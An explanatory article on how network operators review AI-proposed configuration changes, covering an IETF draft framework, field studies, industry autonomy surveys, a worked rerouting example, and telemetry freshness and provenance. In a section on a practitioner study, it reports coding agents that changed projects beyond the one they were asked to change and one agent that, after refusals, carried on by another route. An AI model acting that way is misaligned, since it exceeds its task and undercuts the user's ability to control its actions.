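# Operator Review of AI-Recommended Network Changes: The Context Needed for a Real Decision

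## How an AI recommendation reaches a network operator

Operator review of AI-recommended network changes is a safety control for communication networks. An AI system proposes a change, such as a new route for some traffic or a filter against an attack, and a human operator decides whether to apply it. The work is divided this way because software can read far more measurements than a person can, but the operator knows things about the network and its customers that the measurements don't include. Approval protects the network only if the operator can tell a good proposal from a bad one, which depends a good deal on what happened to the proposal before the operator saw it.

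### Networks, configuration and telemetry

A communication network consists of devices and the links between them. The most important devices here are routers, which choose the outgoing link for each packet of data they receive. The operator is the person who runs the network, often on shift in a control room. Operators watch for alarms, trace faults, and change device settings when load grows, a cable breaks or someone attacks the network. The trade press also uses "operator" for the firm that owns the network, so "network company" is a clearer name for the firm.

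Configuration is the set of instructions stored on a device that determines which neighbours it exchanges routes with, which traffic it blocks, and which traffic it sends first when a link is full. Telemetry is the data devices report about how the network is actually running, such as link load, delay and errors. It can reveal problems that the configuration doesn't show. For example, a correctly configured link may still lose packets because of a dirty connector.

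One wrong change can cut off many users because they share equipment. A high-definition video stream takes roughly 5 megabits per second, so a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) can carry about 20,000 streams at once. Routers also pass routes on to their neighbours. If a change makes one router announce a path that it cannot serve, its neighbours adopt the path and the traffic they send along it is lost, even though their own configuration has not changed. A bad change can even cut the connection the operator needs to correct it.

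KultureGeek's *AT&T et T-Mobile renforcent leurs garde-fous avant les réseaux autonomes*, an article on a French technology site, warns that badly tuned automation can quickly spread a faulty configuration during an outage. As an example of a central error, it cites a national outage at Orange, the French network company, in which a software problem disrupted calls, including those to emergency numbers. The article gives little detail on the outage and does not attribute it to AI, so the example shows only how widely a software fault can spread.

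### From measurement to execution

*A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes the path from measurement to change step by step, which makes it useful for identifying where things can go wrong. The three researchers, from Tsinghua University and Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, posted this version (draft-cui-nmrg-llm-nm-02) in July 2026 as an Internet-Draft, the format for working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual work in progress, not a standard, and no network company has to follow it. It expires on 2 January 2027. The researchers offer it to a research group on network management as a basis for discussion and report no test of the framework.

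The AI system in the draft is an agent built on a large language model (LLM), the type of model behind chatbots, with access to network data and tools. An operator or an automatic trigger creates an agent for one job, such as fault analysis. The management software then assigns the agent an objective, a set of permissions and a session number.

The system next fetches telemetry and settings from the devices through NETCONF, a standard protocol for reading and changing device configuration. The devices often return a field name and a value with no description of what the field means. Cui and colleagues expect a general-purpose LLM to misread such data because its training did not cover the vendor's private vocabulary. Their telemetry module therefore looks up each field in the device manuals and YANG models (YANG is a language for describing a device's settings and their allowed values) and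 attaches the explanation to the value.

The LLM uses this to produce its recommendation. It can also retrieve the network company's own documents and call outside programs such as Batfish, which analyses network configurations for errors. The output is a proposed configuration, a short rationale, and a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how reliable the proposal is.

The proposal then goes through two automatic checks. The syntax check compares it with the YANG model and rejects it if it is malformed. The access check compares it with a list of permissions. Each agent counts as a separate user, and rules set whether it may create, read, update, delete or execute on particular parts of the network. An agent that balances traffic, for example, need not be able to delete a customer's service. When a proposal fails a check, the system returns the error to the LLM, which tries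 again.

The operator sees only proposals that have already passed this loop, so every proposal looks well formed and the mistakes that remain are subtler. Cui and colleagues list several: a configuration that refers to a port that does not exist, a parameter in the wrong unit, or a recommendation that relies on old telemetry, misreads local policy, touches the wrong service or ignores a maintenance window. All of these can be valid in form. Catching them may require facts that staff know but nobody has written down, such as a repair planned for tonight or an exception promised to a customer.

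At the review step the operator can approve, modify, reject or defer. (The data model in the draft's appendix has no value for "defer", one of several signs that the document is unfinished.) Cui and colleagues want the operator to have enough context to judge four things:

- Does the change fit the objective?
- Are the supporting data complete and fresh?
- Is the scope acceptable, that is, the part of the network that the change affects?
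- Does the change need more verification, or a decision by someone more senior?

Their example of a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops responding, shows why automatic checks cannot settle these questions. The agent proposes a filter that drops the hostile packets. The filter may be configured correctly and still block paying customers whose traffic resembles the attack. Whether that is tolerable depends on who those customers are and what the company has agreed with them.

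Once the operator approves, the system sends the configuration to the ordinary network management system, which installs it on the devices. An audit record stores the decision and the command. The draft reserves final authority over high-impact changes for a human, but Cui and colleagues list as an open research question how to make review "a meaningful control step rather than a procedural confirmation".

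### What engineers found at ShowNet

Nakamura and Eguchi (2026) measured the quality of such recommendations in a field study, *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* They gave an LLM chatbot to engineers at ShowNet, a large demonstration network that a team builds every year for the Interop Tokyo trade exhibition. In 2025 it had about 700 devices, with routers and switches from eight vendors. Over two weeks, 105 engineers used the chatbot: 27 experts who designed and led the network, 41 junior engineers and 37 specialists from equipment vendors. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and could search ShowNet's design documents, read the list of open tasks, and log in to devices to run commands.

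Nakamura and Eguchi disabled the software's ability to change device configurations because they feared disrupting the exhibition. Their study therefore covers how an AI system reads the network and gives advice, but not the approval or execution of changes.

Participants could mark an answer as helpful or faulty. They rated 389 answers and marked 265 of them (68.1%) as helpful. Experts and junior engineers gave similar shares of positive ratings, at 71.2% and 69.8%, but vendor specialists gave 43.8%, based on only 32 ratings. Nakamura and Eguchi attribute the lower figure to the specialists having received slides instead of a briefing and asking for things the chatbot could not know or do. Answers about the current state of devices had the highest share of positive ratings, at 77.0%, compared with 58.7% for troubleshooting. This difference matters for operator review because a proposed repair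 starts from a diagnosis.

The chatbot also ran 1,427 commands on the devices, and 85.1% of them produced no syntax error, but a command with valid syntax can still be useless. One participant asked for all core links that used a certain routing protocol but lacked the right packet-size setting. This takes two steps, finding the links and then checking the setting, but the model tried to do both in one command. Some routers rejected the command as invalid, while others ran it and returned no clear result. In other cases, the model assumed the wrong operating system for a Cisco router and wrote its configuration in the wrong syntax, and once it listed task tickets that did not exist.

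The headline figure may not represent all 4,007 answers, because participants rated only 9.7% of them and nobody knows whether the other 3,618 were better or worse. The ratings also measure how helpful an answer seemed to the engineer at the time. An engineer who missed an error would probably have rated the answer as helpful, and missed errors matter most for approval.

GPT-4.1 is also an old model. It dates from April 2025, and several generations of models have followed it. Nakamura and Eguchi expected models that reason through intermediate steps to handle device commands better. The 68.1% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of a 2026 system's reliability.

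Newer evidence comes mostly from live networks and covers what AI systems do there more than how often they are right. In June 2026 TM Forum, a telecom industry association, validated a system that Ericsson and the Australian network company NBN Co use against a weather effect that bends radio signals and degrades wireless broadband. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), which relies on Ericsson's description, an AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, carries out a fix and reverses it automatically if necessary, with no person involved in the standard flow. This goes well beyond what the ShowNet team was willing to enable a year earlier. But a validation certifies that a system has certain capabilities without establishing how often its proposals will be wrong.

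### How far network companies let AI act in late 2026

The NBN Co system is ahead of common practice. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, November 2026) reports that network companies usually deploy agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and eventually aim for agents to decide and execute by themselves.

The industry measures network autonomy on a TM Forum scale from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). At Level 3, according to the TM Forum text that Nokia hosts, machines help people make decisions and still rely on human oversight. At Level 4, the system observes, analyses, decides and executes, and people still help set the goal. According to Telecoms Tech News, companies earn Level 4 for one task in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network, so a company with two such certificates may be at Level 2 or 3 overall.

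Estimates of how autonomous networks are today differ by more than a level. TM Forum places most network companies between Levels 2 and 3. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that in TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their own company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. The article also includes a much lower estimate from the consultancy Accenture, which found 79% of companies still at Level 0 or 1, and TM Forum's admission that its evaluation tool is too subjective.

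Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* reports how 45 companies assessed themselves using a tool that Bain works on with TM Forum. The automation of network changes scored lowest of all the areas tested, with a mean of 1.9, while energy saving, service assurance and network optimisation each averaged 3.9. Bain is a consultancy that advises companies on such programmes, so it has little reason to understate progress. The low score fits other evidence that network companies are readier to let software monitor and tune their networks than reconfigure them.

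TeckNexus' *AI Agents in Telecom* reports that 54% of 50 network companies still have a person execute every action the AI recommends. At another 42%, the AI completes routine work alone and a person handles the exceptions. None has removed the person altogether. TeckNexus sells the full version of this research, and the count includes customer-service agents, so it is only a rough guide to what happens on the network side.

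Equipment makers, which have products to sell, also publish surveys. Nispel's *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking* reports that 89% of leaders would trust AI agents with specific, narrow network actions without human oversight, but only 10% would allow fully autonomous decisions. Nispel is an executive at Extreme Networks, which sells AI networking, and he gives no sample size. IBM, also a vendor, reports in *Navigating autonomous networks* that 6% of network companies run highly autonomous networks today and that a projected 22% will be at Level 4 within three years.

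The actions that already run without approval are mostly narrow and familiar. AT&T's software analyses trouble tickets and in some cases makes the repair, according to Reuters' *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*. T-Mobile's software adjusts antennas when a neighbouring site fails. It made around 30,000 such adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, by the company's count, which is more than a control room could have reviewed beforehand. Verizon made 70 million automated changes in 2025 (TeckNexus, 2026), an average of more than two per second, but that figure does not separate AI from older automation.

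People are still involved in the harder problems. AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters in October 2026 that handing over whole networks is still "years away". Nokia and Google Cloud have put six AI agents into Nokia's fault-management product but kept engineers in the approval loop. InfoCom's *NGMN* (2026) reports that Laurent Leboucher of Orange, who chairs the mobile industry alliance NGMN, wants guardrails and human intervention where necessary, but also expects network companies to take controlled risks as they learn. Operators will therefore probably keep reviewing approval requests for some years, mostly for changes that are too unusual or too consequential to automate.

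### A rerouting request at 14:10

An invented example shows what such a request can look like. A network company connects cities X and Y by a direct link of 100 Gb/s. A second path between them runs through city Z and also has 100 Gb/s. At 14:10 an AI system recommends moving 30 Gb/s of traffic from the direct link to the path through Z. The direct link is nearly full, and on a full link packets queue up and some get lost. The proposal has passed the syntax and access checks, and the system gives it a confidence score of 90 out of 100. The operator sees these figures:

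| Path | Capacity | Load now | Load after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct link, X to Y | 100 Gb/s | 92 Gb/s | 62 Gb/s |
| Path through Z | 100 Gb/s | 55 Gb/s | 85 Gb/s |

The arithmetic is correct. The change relieves the direct link and leaves 15 Gb/s free on the path through Z, and the busier of the two paths is then at 85% instead of 92%. On these figures the change looks safe, and an operator with other alarms waiting would have little reason to delay it. The traffic fits if the load on the path through Z really is 55 Gb/s at 14:10, but the table doesn't show whose traffic the 30 Gb/s is or what else depends on that path.

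## Checking the objective: what the change is for and what it must not break

The 30 Gb/s in the 14:10 request includes voice calls. A voice packet takes 14 milliseconds (ms) to get from X to Y on the direct link but would take 26 ms on the path through Z, which exceeds the network company's 20 ms limit for voice. Engineers will also start maintenance on that path at 15:00. The AI system didn't account for the voice limit or the maintenance because the company had instructed it only to keep every link below 90% load.

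| | Now | After the change | Limit | Did the AI system have the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load on the direct link | 92% | 62% | Below 90% | Yes |
| Load on the path through Z | 55% | 85% | Below 90% | Yes |
| Voice delay, X to Y | 14 ms | 26 ms | 20 ms | No |

The proposal follows the instruction exactly, but it is a bad change. It brings one link back under its load target by breaking the voice limit, and the traffic would have to move again within 50 minutes. The syntax and access checks could not catch these problems.

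### When load stands in for service

Link load is a convenient objective because routers report it all the time, but customers notice delay, lost packets and interruptions, which depend only partly on load. *The Case for Hop-by-Hop Traffic Engineering* (2020) criticises the common practice of choosing routes that minimise the load on the busiest link. Applications run just as well over a link at 60% load as over one at 40%, and the longer paths needed to reach the lower figure can hurt traffic that is sensitive to delay. The paper recommends keeping around 10% of capacity free for sudden peaks and then choosing the fastest paths. By that standard, the 90% target in the example is sensible, but the company left out the preference for the fastest paths.

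*A Comparison of Approaches for Traffic Engineering in IP and MPLS Networks* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about planning for link failures. Engineers can often cut the worst-case load a good deal by sending traffic far from the shortest path, but the added delay may be unacceptable, so they need to limit delay too. Both papers predate LLM agents. The fault lies in the objective, and a better model given the same objective would probably make the same mistake.

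A delay limit would supply the constraint missing from the example, but it would not help where two legitimate goals conflict. *GATE* (Bothra, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and two American universities on routing in large networks, lists five goals that network companies balance: enough bandwidth, low delay, few disruptions, low cost and fairness between customers. Suppose two 10 Gb/s links lie end to end. Customer A needs both links, B only the first and C only the second, and each wants 10 Gb/s. To carry the most traffic, the network should shut A out and give B and C 10 Gb/s each, for a total of 20 Gb/s. Under max-min fairness, which makes the smallest share as large as possible, each customer gets 5 Gb/s, for a total of 15 Gb/s.

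Both answers are optimal for their own goal, and only the company can choose between them. Bothra and colleagues write that business needs define what "optimal" means, and that those needs change. Existing systems often give operators limited guidance on why two requests conflict or how to resolve the conflict, according to *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* (2026).

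### Intent, and what translation into configuration loses

In intent-based networking, the operator states what the network should achieve and software works out the configuration. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines intent as a set of operational goals and outcomes, declared "without specifying how to achieve or implement them". An instruction to build a tunnel from A to B over a particular path is not intent under this definition, because it prescribes the method. The document, RFC 9315, records the consensus of the research group to which Cui and colleagues later offered their framework, but it is not an internet standard.

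Several of their examples also rank the goals. In one, the network should maximize utilization even if delay and packet loss increase, unless service levels have deteriorated by 20% or more from their historical mean. If the historical mean for voice in the worked example is 14 ms, this exception applies from 16.8 ms and would have ruled out the reroute even without a written 20 ms limit.

Few operators will write such a complete statement on the first attempt. Clemm and colleagues call the process "one touch but not one shot" because ideally the system takes over once the operator expresses the intent, but reaching a usable statement can take several rounds of questions about missing values and conflicting goals.

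Information is lost at each step from the company's goals to the configuration. The company in the example wants clear calls and links that don't overflow. The instruction to the AI system includes only the load target, and the resulting configuration contains only a route. An operator cannot recover the instruction or the company's goals from the configuration alone.

A request can also fit more than one configuration. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) notes that requests and configurations rarely match one-to-one, and that operators add ambiguity when they use one vendor's terms for another vendor's equipment. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, show how a request can fit several configurations even when the LLM makes no error. They worked with access control lists, which determine the packets a router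 lets through, and route maps, which determine the routes it accepts or passes on. Both are ordered lists of rules in which the first matching rule applies.

The researchers asked GPT-4 for a rule that permits certain routes and sets a value on them, and it wrote the rule correctly. The route map already contained rules that block some of the same routes. Those routes pass if the new rule is at the top of the list, but an older rule blocks them first if the new one is at the bottom. The request did not specify the rule's position, so GPT-4 could not infer which result the operator wanted.

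Such overlaps are common in some networks. In a large cloud network, Mondal and colleagues examined 237 access control lists and found 69 in which at least two rules gave opposite instructions for the same packet. Of these, 48 had more than 20 overlaps. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 access control lists had conflicting rules. That share fell to about 18.6% when the researchers excluded pairs in which one rule is a special case of the other. But only 2 of the 169 campus route maps had any overlap, so the size of the problem depends on the network and the type of list. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies overlapping rules and unstated priorities as the most common sources of ambiguity in practice.

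Mondal and colleagues propose to remedy this by asking the operator about results. Their tool, Clarify, compares the possible positions of a new rule, finds a specific route whose handling depends on the position, and prompts the operator to decide whether that route should pass. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining positions, so even 100 overlapping rules would take only about seven questions. In a small artificial network, the researchers built 14 route maps with 17 such questions. They call the work "only a toy demonstration", and the prototype can place a rule only at the top or bottom of a list. Still, an operator can judge whether a specific route should pass far more reliably than whether a rule is in the right place.

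A system must detect that something is wrong with a request before it can ask a good question about it, and current models are unreliable at this. In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026) tested small open models that turn requests into service-level objectives, which are measurable targets such as a maximum delay. When they reworded requests in realistic ways, the best-performing models rejected fewer of the invalid ones in 15 of 16 test configurations. Larger models may do better. But operators do not phrase requests like test questions, so a reviewer should not assume that a request was sound because the system accepted it.

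### What the reviewer needs to see

To judge whether a change serves the right objective, the operator needs four things besides the configuration:

- the original request, in its own words
- the limits in force
- the alternatives that the system considered
- the projected result of doing nothing

The data model in the draft by Cui and colleagues has no field for any of the four. The AI system's response consists of a configuration, a confidence score and, if it fails, an error reason. The review record adds a task number, which the operator might be able to use to find the objective if another system stores it. A product that followed the data model literally would send the 14:10 request with a score of 90 and no mention of voice.

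The operator needs the original wording of the request because a summary written by the same LLM would repeat any misreading. They also need to know who made the request and when. Clemm and colleagues explain that intent normally stays in force until someone withdraws it, so a proposal may come from an instruction written for last year's network. The request may also have been wrong from the start. In the example, "Keep every link below 90%" accurately records what the company asked for but leaves out what it needed.

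A complete and precise list of limits would have exposed the voice problem at once. An entry such as "Voice delay: 20 ms" is not precise enough, because it could mean one-way or round-trip delay, for the average packet or the slowest one. A limit can also stay on the list after the contract behind it ends, and then it blocks useful changes for no reason. Each limit therefore needs a unit, a measurement method and an owner who can confirm that it still applies.

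Alternatives show the operator what the recommended change gives up. In the example, the system could instead move 5 Gb/s of file backups, which tolerate delay, and leave the calls where they are. The direct link would then run at 87% and the path through Z at 60%, with voice still at about 14 ms. The maintenance at 15:00 would still be a problem, but for 5 Gb/s of traffic instead of 30. An AI system given only the load target has no basis for ranking this option higher and may rank it lower, because it leaves the busiest link at 87% instead of 85%. A list of alternatives can therefore look thorough even though every option is based on the same incomplete objective. It can also consist of one serious option and several poor ones, which makes the recommendation look better than it is.

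The baseline for these checks is the projected result of doing nothing. Cui and colleagues want the system to state, for example, that packet loss will rise by a given percentage within a given time unless someone acts. They don't explain how to calculate the figure.

Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, made this kind of comparison under much easier conditions. They had ten AI models repair a small emulated network with one router and six hosts, and tracked every fault in a symbolic model of the network. For each command, they compared the smallest number of repairs still needed before and after it. They counted the command as progress if the number fell and as harm if it rose. Nothing in the symbolic model changes between commands, so the number before a command is also the result of doing nothing.

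An operator can't judge a command from its text alone, because the same command could help in one state of the network and do harm or nothing in another. In about 12 to 15% of the test scenarios, the simulated fault had not cut any connection, so there was nothing to repair. Labarta and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the benchmark. The percentage doesn't measure how often live networks are better left alone, but these scenarios illustrate why the options should include doing nothing.

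A live network keeps changing while the operator decides, so the baseline has to be a forecast. Earlier research cited by Bothra and colleagues found that demand swung by an average of 35% within five minutes. The load on one link probably varies less because it combines many demands, but even small swings matter on the direct link in the example. A 9% rise in load would fill the link and cause packet loss, while a 3% fall would bring it below the 90% target without any network change. A system that forecasts too much growth will make almost any action look worthwhile, and if the forecast uses the same faulty data as the recommendation, the two will be consistent but wrong. The operator should at least see the period the forecast covers and how accurate earlier forecasts were.

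### Knowledge that telemetry lacks

Measurements taken at 14:10 don't show the maintenance planned for 15:00, because the path through Z works normally until the engineers start. They don't show customer exceptions either, and Cui and colleagues say the same of escalation procedures and the local tolerance for risk.

*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2026) sorts what a control system can know into four layers. The lowest holds raw measurements such as link counters. The second describes the current situation, including which services a problem affects. The third contains policies, along with models that predict what an action would do, and the highest adds outside sources such as documentation and past incidents. The AI system in the example worked with the lowest layer and one load limit from the third.

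Some of the missing knowledge is easy to supply. Most network companies keep a maintenance calendar, and software can compare the path and time of each proposed change with its entries. The approval request could include a line such as "maintenance on this path starts in 50 minutes". A register of customer exceptions can work the same way if each entry names the affected service, the person responsible and an expiry date. Both records can be wrong, because engineers postpone work without updating the calendar, and a salesperson may agree to an exception by phone and never record it. The request should show when someone last confirmed an entry. If the software finds no maintenance, the request should read "no maintenance found" rather than "no maintenance planned".

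Tolerance for risk is harder to record because it depends on circumstances. An operator might refuse a 26 ms delay on a quiet afternoon but accept it for ten minutes if the direct link were about to fail, since a slightly delayed call is better than a lost one. The company can write down the clear cases, such as who may exceed the voice limit and for how long. For the rest, the approval screen needs a place for operators to add what they know, so that the next shift sees their remarks if the same proposal comes up. Someone at the company also needs to turn repeated remarks into written limits.

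### What software practitioners weigh when an agent asks

There is better evidence on how people make such decisions in software development, where AI agents regularly ask for permission to edit files or run commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others on the patterns they had found. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions:

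| Response | Share of 107 |
| --- | --- |
| More willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More willing if the agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More willing if the access has clear bounds | 81.3% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Less willing if the request does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
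| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant full administrator rights | 56.1% |

Practitioners thus weigh an action's possible harm along with its fit to the task. But only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. These figures are self-reported, so actual attention may well be lower.

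Interviewees also described agents that made unintended changes without necessarily exceeding their permissions. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects as well. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited a project's introductory document. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish between what an agent is allowed to do and what the user asked for.

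The percentages do not apply to network operators. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, more than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, and the questions concerned software agents. Developers also usually set the agent's task themselves and can often restore an earlier version of a file, whereas an operator may receive a proposal started by an automatic trigger, and nobody can restore a dropped call. If people who set a task find it hard to judge whether the agent's work fits it, an operator who did not set the task will probably find it harder.

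The gap itself also exists in networks, because access rules there limit what an agent may change but don't specify the purpose of the change. An agent allowed to move traffic between X and Y had every permission it needed for the 14:10 proposal.

A rejection can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusal. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. If the operator in the example rejects the path through Z without giving a reason, the AI system may next propose a path through another city with a voice delay of 24 ms. If the operator also states that voice delay must stay within 20 ms, and the system stores that as a limit, it should not propose the second path.

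## Checking the data: freshness, completeness and provenance

The table in the 14:10 request gives the load on the path through Z as 55 Gb/s "now", but a router took that reading at 14:02. The operator is busy with another alarm and doesn't approve the proposal until 14:20. When the change takes effect at 14:22, the path is carrying 75 Gb/s. The change adds 30 Gb/s, which brings the total to 105 Gb/s on a path that can carry 100. This causes packet loss on the path through Z, when the change was supposed to prevent packet loss on the direct link.

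### How a measurement ages

In the example, the router reports its load every five minutes, and the AI system requests the data just before a new report is due. Every later step, from converting and storing the figures to installing the configuration, adds delay. The table assumes the load on the path rises at a steady 1 Gb/s per minute.

| Step | Delay | Time at the end of the step | Actual load on the path through Z |
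| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Router takes the reading | | 14:02 | 55 Gb/s |
| Time since the last sample | 5 min | 14:07 | 60 Gb/s |
| Processing | 1 min | 14:08 | 61 Gb/s |
| AI reasoning | 2 min | 14:10 | 63 Gb/s |
| Wait for review | 10 min | 14:20 | 73 Gb/s |
| Execution | 2 min | 14:22 | 75 Gb/s |

The age of the data when the change takes effect is the sum of the delays:

age at execution = time since the last sample + processing + AI reasoning + wait for review + execution delay

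Here the total is 5 + 1 + 2 + 10 + 2 = 20 minutes. Half of it is the wait for review, so a faster AI model would save two minutes at most. The request's creation time, 14:10, is accurate but can also mislead, because the load figure was already eight minutes old by then. The operator needs to see when the router took the reading and how long execution usually takes.

Whether 20 minutes is too old depends on how fast the quantity changes and how much room the change leaves. According to the figures in the request, the path through Z would carry 85 Gb/s after the change, which is 5 Gb/s below the company's 90% limit and 15 Gb/s below capacity. Dividing each margin by the rate of increase gives the maximum acceptable age of the data, which is 5 minutes for the limit and 15 minutes for capacity. The proposal was therefore already too old for the company's limit when the operator first saw it.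 Immediate approval at 14:10 would have put the path at 95 Gb/s at 14:12, over the limit but still below capacity.

On a quiet night, when the load rises by only 0.1 Gb/s per minute, the same reading would stay usable for 50 minutes. Because a router's model number stays the same for years but a link can fail within a second, a single rule such as "no data older than ten minutes" would reject some harmless proposals and let dangerous ones through. The rate of increase is also an estimate from past readings, and that estimate is least reliable during a fault or an attack, when the load can jump.

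A recent figure can still mislead if it is an average. Routers typically count the bytes they send, and software calculates the average load by dividing the increase between two readings by the time between them. Suppose that over five minutes the path through Z carried 50 Gb/s, except for 30 seconds when it was full at 100 Gb/s. The average is 55 Gb/s, the same as for a steady load of 55 Gb/s, although customers may have lost packets during the peak. An average also lags behind a rising load, by about half its interval if the rise is steady. The operator should see the averaging interval next to the figure, and ideally also the highest short-term load or the number of dropped packets.

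### Stale, missing, contradictory and wrongly labelled data

Old data are only one kind of bad data, and a new reading does not cure the others.

| Problem | Example on the path through Z | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale | The load was 55 Gb/s at 14:02 and is 73 Gb/s at 14:20 | A new reading |
| Missing | The router sent no reading and the software stored a zero | Marking the gap and finding its cause |
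| Contradictory | One router reports sending 55 Gb/s, and the router at the other end reports receiving 60 Gb/s | Comparing the times of both readings |
| Wrongly labelled | The 55 Gb/s belongs to another link | Tracing the reading back to its source |

Missing data do the most harm when they look like a measurement. Claise, Quilbeuf and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Data Manifest for Contextualized Telemetry Data* that some devices may wrongly report a counter as zero when software collects readings faster than the device can deliver them. A false zero would make the path through Z look empty, and an AI system looking for spare capacity would pick it first.

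Some devices also automatically lengthen the interval between readings to reduce their workload, so a company that configured one reading per minute may get one every five minutes. Claise and colleagues define a field in which the device reports the interval it actually uses, so that software can tell a deliberate slowdown from lost data. Without that field, the data may become older just when the network is busiest, and an operator who sees only the configured interval would not notice. When telemetry is insufficient, Cui and colleagues want the system to lower its confidence score and note the gap in the audit record.

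Two readings that disagree can both be correct if they were taken at different times. The 55 and 60 Gb/s in the table are consistent, with the load rising by 1 Gb/s per minute, if the second router took its reading five minutes later. If both readings are from the same moment, at least one is wrong, because a router cannot receive more over a link than its neighbour sends. Software that averages them to 57.5 Gb/s hides the disagreement, so the operator should see both values with their times.

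Wrong labels are harder to notice because the number looks normal. According to Claise and colleagues, a device's name usually identifies its role in the network, not the hardware. When engineers replace a faulty router, the new one often takes over its name, and the old router's history then appears to belong to the new one. The collection software has to record where one device's data ends and the next one's begins, but it may not be notified of the replacement.

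Timestamps can also be wrong. A device may send a value some time after observing it. If the software stores only the arrival time, a reading that spent five minutes in a queue looks new, and the sum calculated above is too small. Claise and colleagues therefore require the collector to keep the observation time.

### What the configuration states and what the device uses

The operator also needs to know the path's capacity to compare it with the load, and an AI system may take that capacity from the configuration. *Network Management Datastore Architecture (NMDA)* (Bjorklund, Schoenwaelder and colleagues, 2018) explains why this can go wrong. Published as RFC 8342, it is a proposed internet standard that separates the settings a device should use from those it does use.

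The names in RFC 8342 are confusing because an engineer who reads the "running" configuration does not necessarily learn which settings the device is using. The running configuration is the current configuration stored on the device, and it may contain inactive parts or templates that still need filling in. The device removes the inactive parts and fills in the templates to produce the "intended" configuration, which it then tries to apply. The settings it actually uses are in a separate "operational" store, together with status information and statistics.

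The intended and operational settings can differ because a change takes time to reach the hardware, because a device has negotiated a different value with its neighbour, or because some hardware is missing. Suppose the path through Z consists of four parallel 25 Gb/s links, and an engineer has removed the interface card for one of them. The intended configuration still lists four links. RFC 8342 allows this deliberately, because otherwise removing a card could invalidate the stored configuration that the device uses when it restarts. A system that adds up the configured links would calculate a capacity of 100 Gb/s, but the path can carry only 75 Gb/s. Even if the load really were 55 Gb/s, adding another 30 Gb/s would bring it to 85 Gb/s, which is more than the path can carry.

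Comparing the two stores reveals the missing link, because it appears in the intended configuration but not in the operational one. For each setting in use, the device should also report an origin, such as the intended configuration, a negotiation with another system, or a default value. This can keep the operator from approving a useless change, since editing a configured value may achieve nothing if a negotiated value overrides it. If the device cannot determine the origin, it should report "unknown".

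Comparing configuration stores has limits. Just after a change, the operational store can contain both old and new settings until the device has released the old ones. RFC 8342 also does not require every management protocol to provide access to all the stores. An approval request that relies on configuration data should therefore state which store the system read and when.

### Source, time, version and method

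Provenance is the record of where a piece of evidence came from, which version it is, and when and how a system collected it. Cui and colleagues want telemetry, topology and configuration data to carry their source, timestamp, scope and collection method. For documents that the LLM retrieves, they want a record of the identifier, version, timestamp and scope. A design document from last year may list a link that the company has since removed, so the LLM can quote the document accurately and still be wrong about the network. But the only time they list for the audit record is when the operator acted, which is not enough to work out how old the evidence was.

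A short label on the load figure could be enough, such as "55 Gb/s, observed at 14:02 on router X1, momentary value, reported every 5 minutes". The operator could see at a glance that the figure is too old for a path where the load is rising.

Claise and colleagues give the most detailed method for keeping such labels for telemetry. Their "data manifest" has two parts. One describes the device, including its vendor, model and software version. The version matters because a known bug may explain a strange value. The other part records which data the collector requested, whether the device reports at intervals or only when a value changes, and the interval in use.

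The collector has to store the manifest along with the data. A manifest generated later from the device's current state may not match the data, because engineers may have upgraded the software since then. For a reading observed at 14:02, the system looks up the latest manifest that took effect at or before 14:02. If updates are missing, it must mark the context as unknown or provisional instead of assuming that the last manifest still applied. This display is accurate and shows the operator which figures to check by hand, but most network companies would be tempted to skip the rule because a screen full of "unknown" looks like a broken product.

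The manifest is an Internet-Draft from an IETF working group. The IETF's steering group is evaluating the version of 15 November 2026, which is intended to become a proposed standard. It is therefore much further along in the standards process than the individual draft by Cui and colleagues. However, only the part about the device would be binding. The part about collection is an example in an appendix, because the modelling language lacks a feature it needs.

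A more serious gap for operator review is that the manifest covers only data as they leave the device, not the calculations that follow. An AI system rarely shows raw counters; it shows averages, totals and forecasts, and an error in calculating them would not appear in the manifest. The company has to record those calculations itself.

Provenance data can also help attackers, who can act between a device's readings if they know when it takes them. Claise and colleagues therefore advise companies to expose only the details that suit their environment, so some labels may be missing on purpose.

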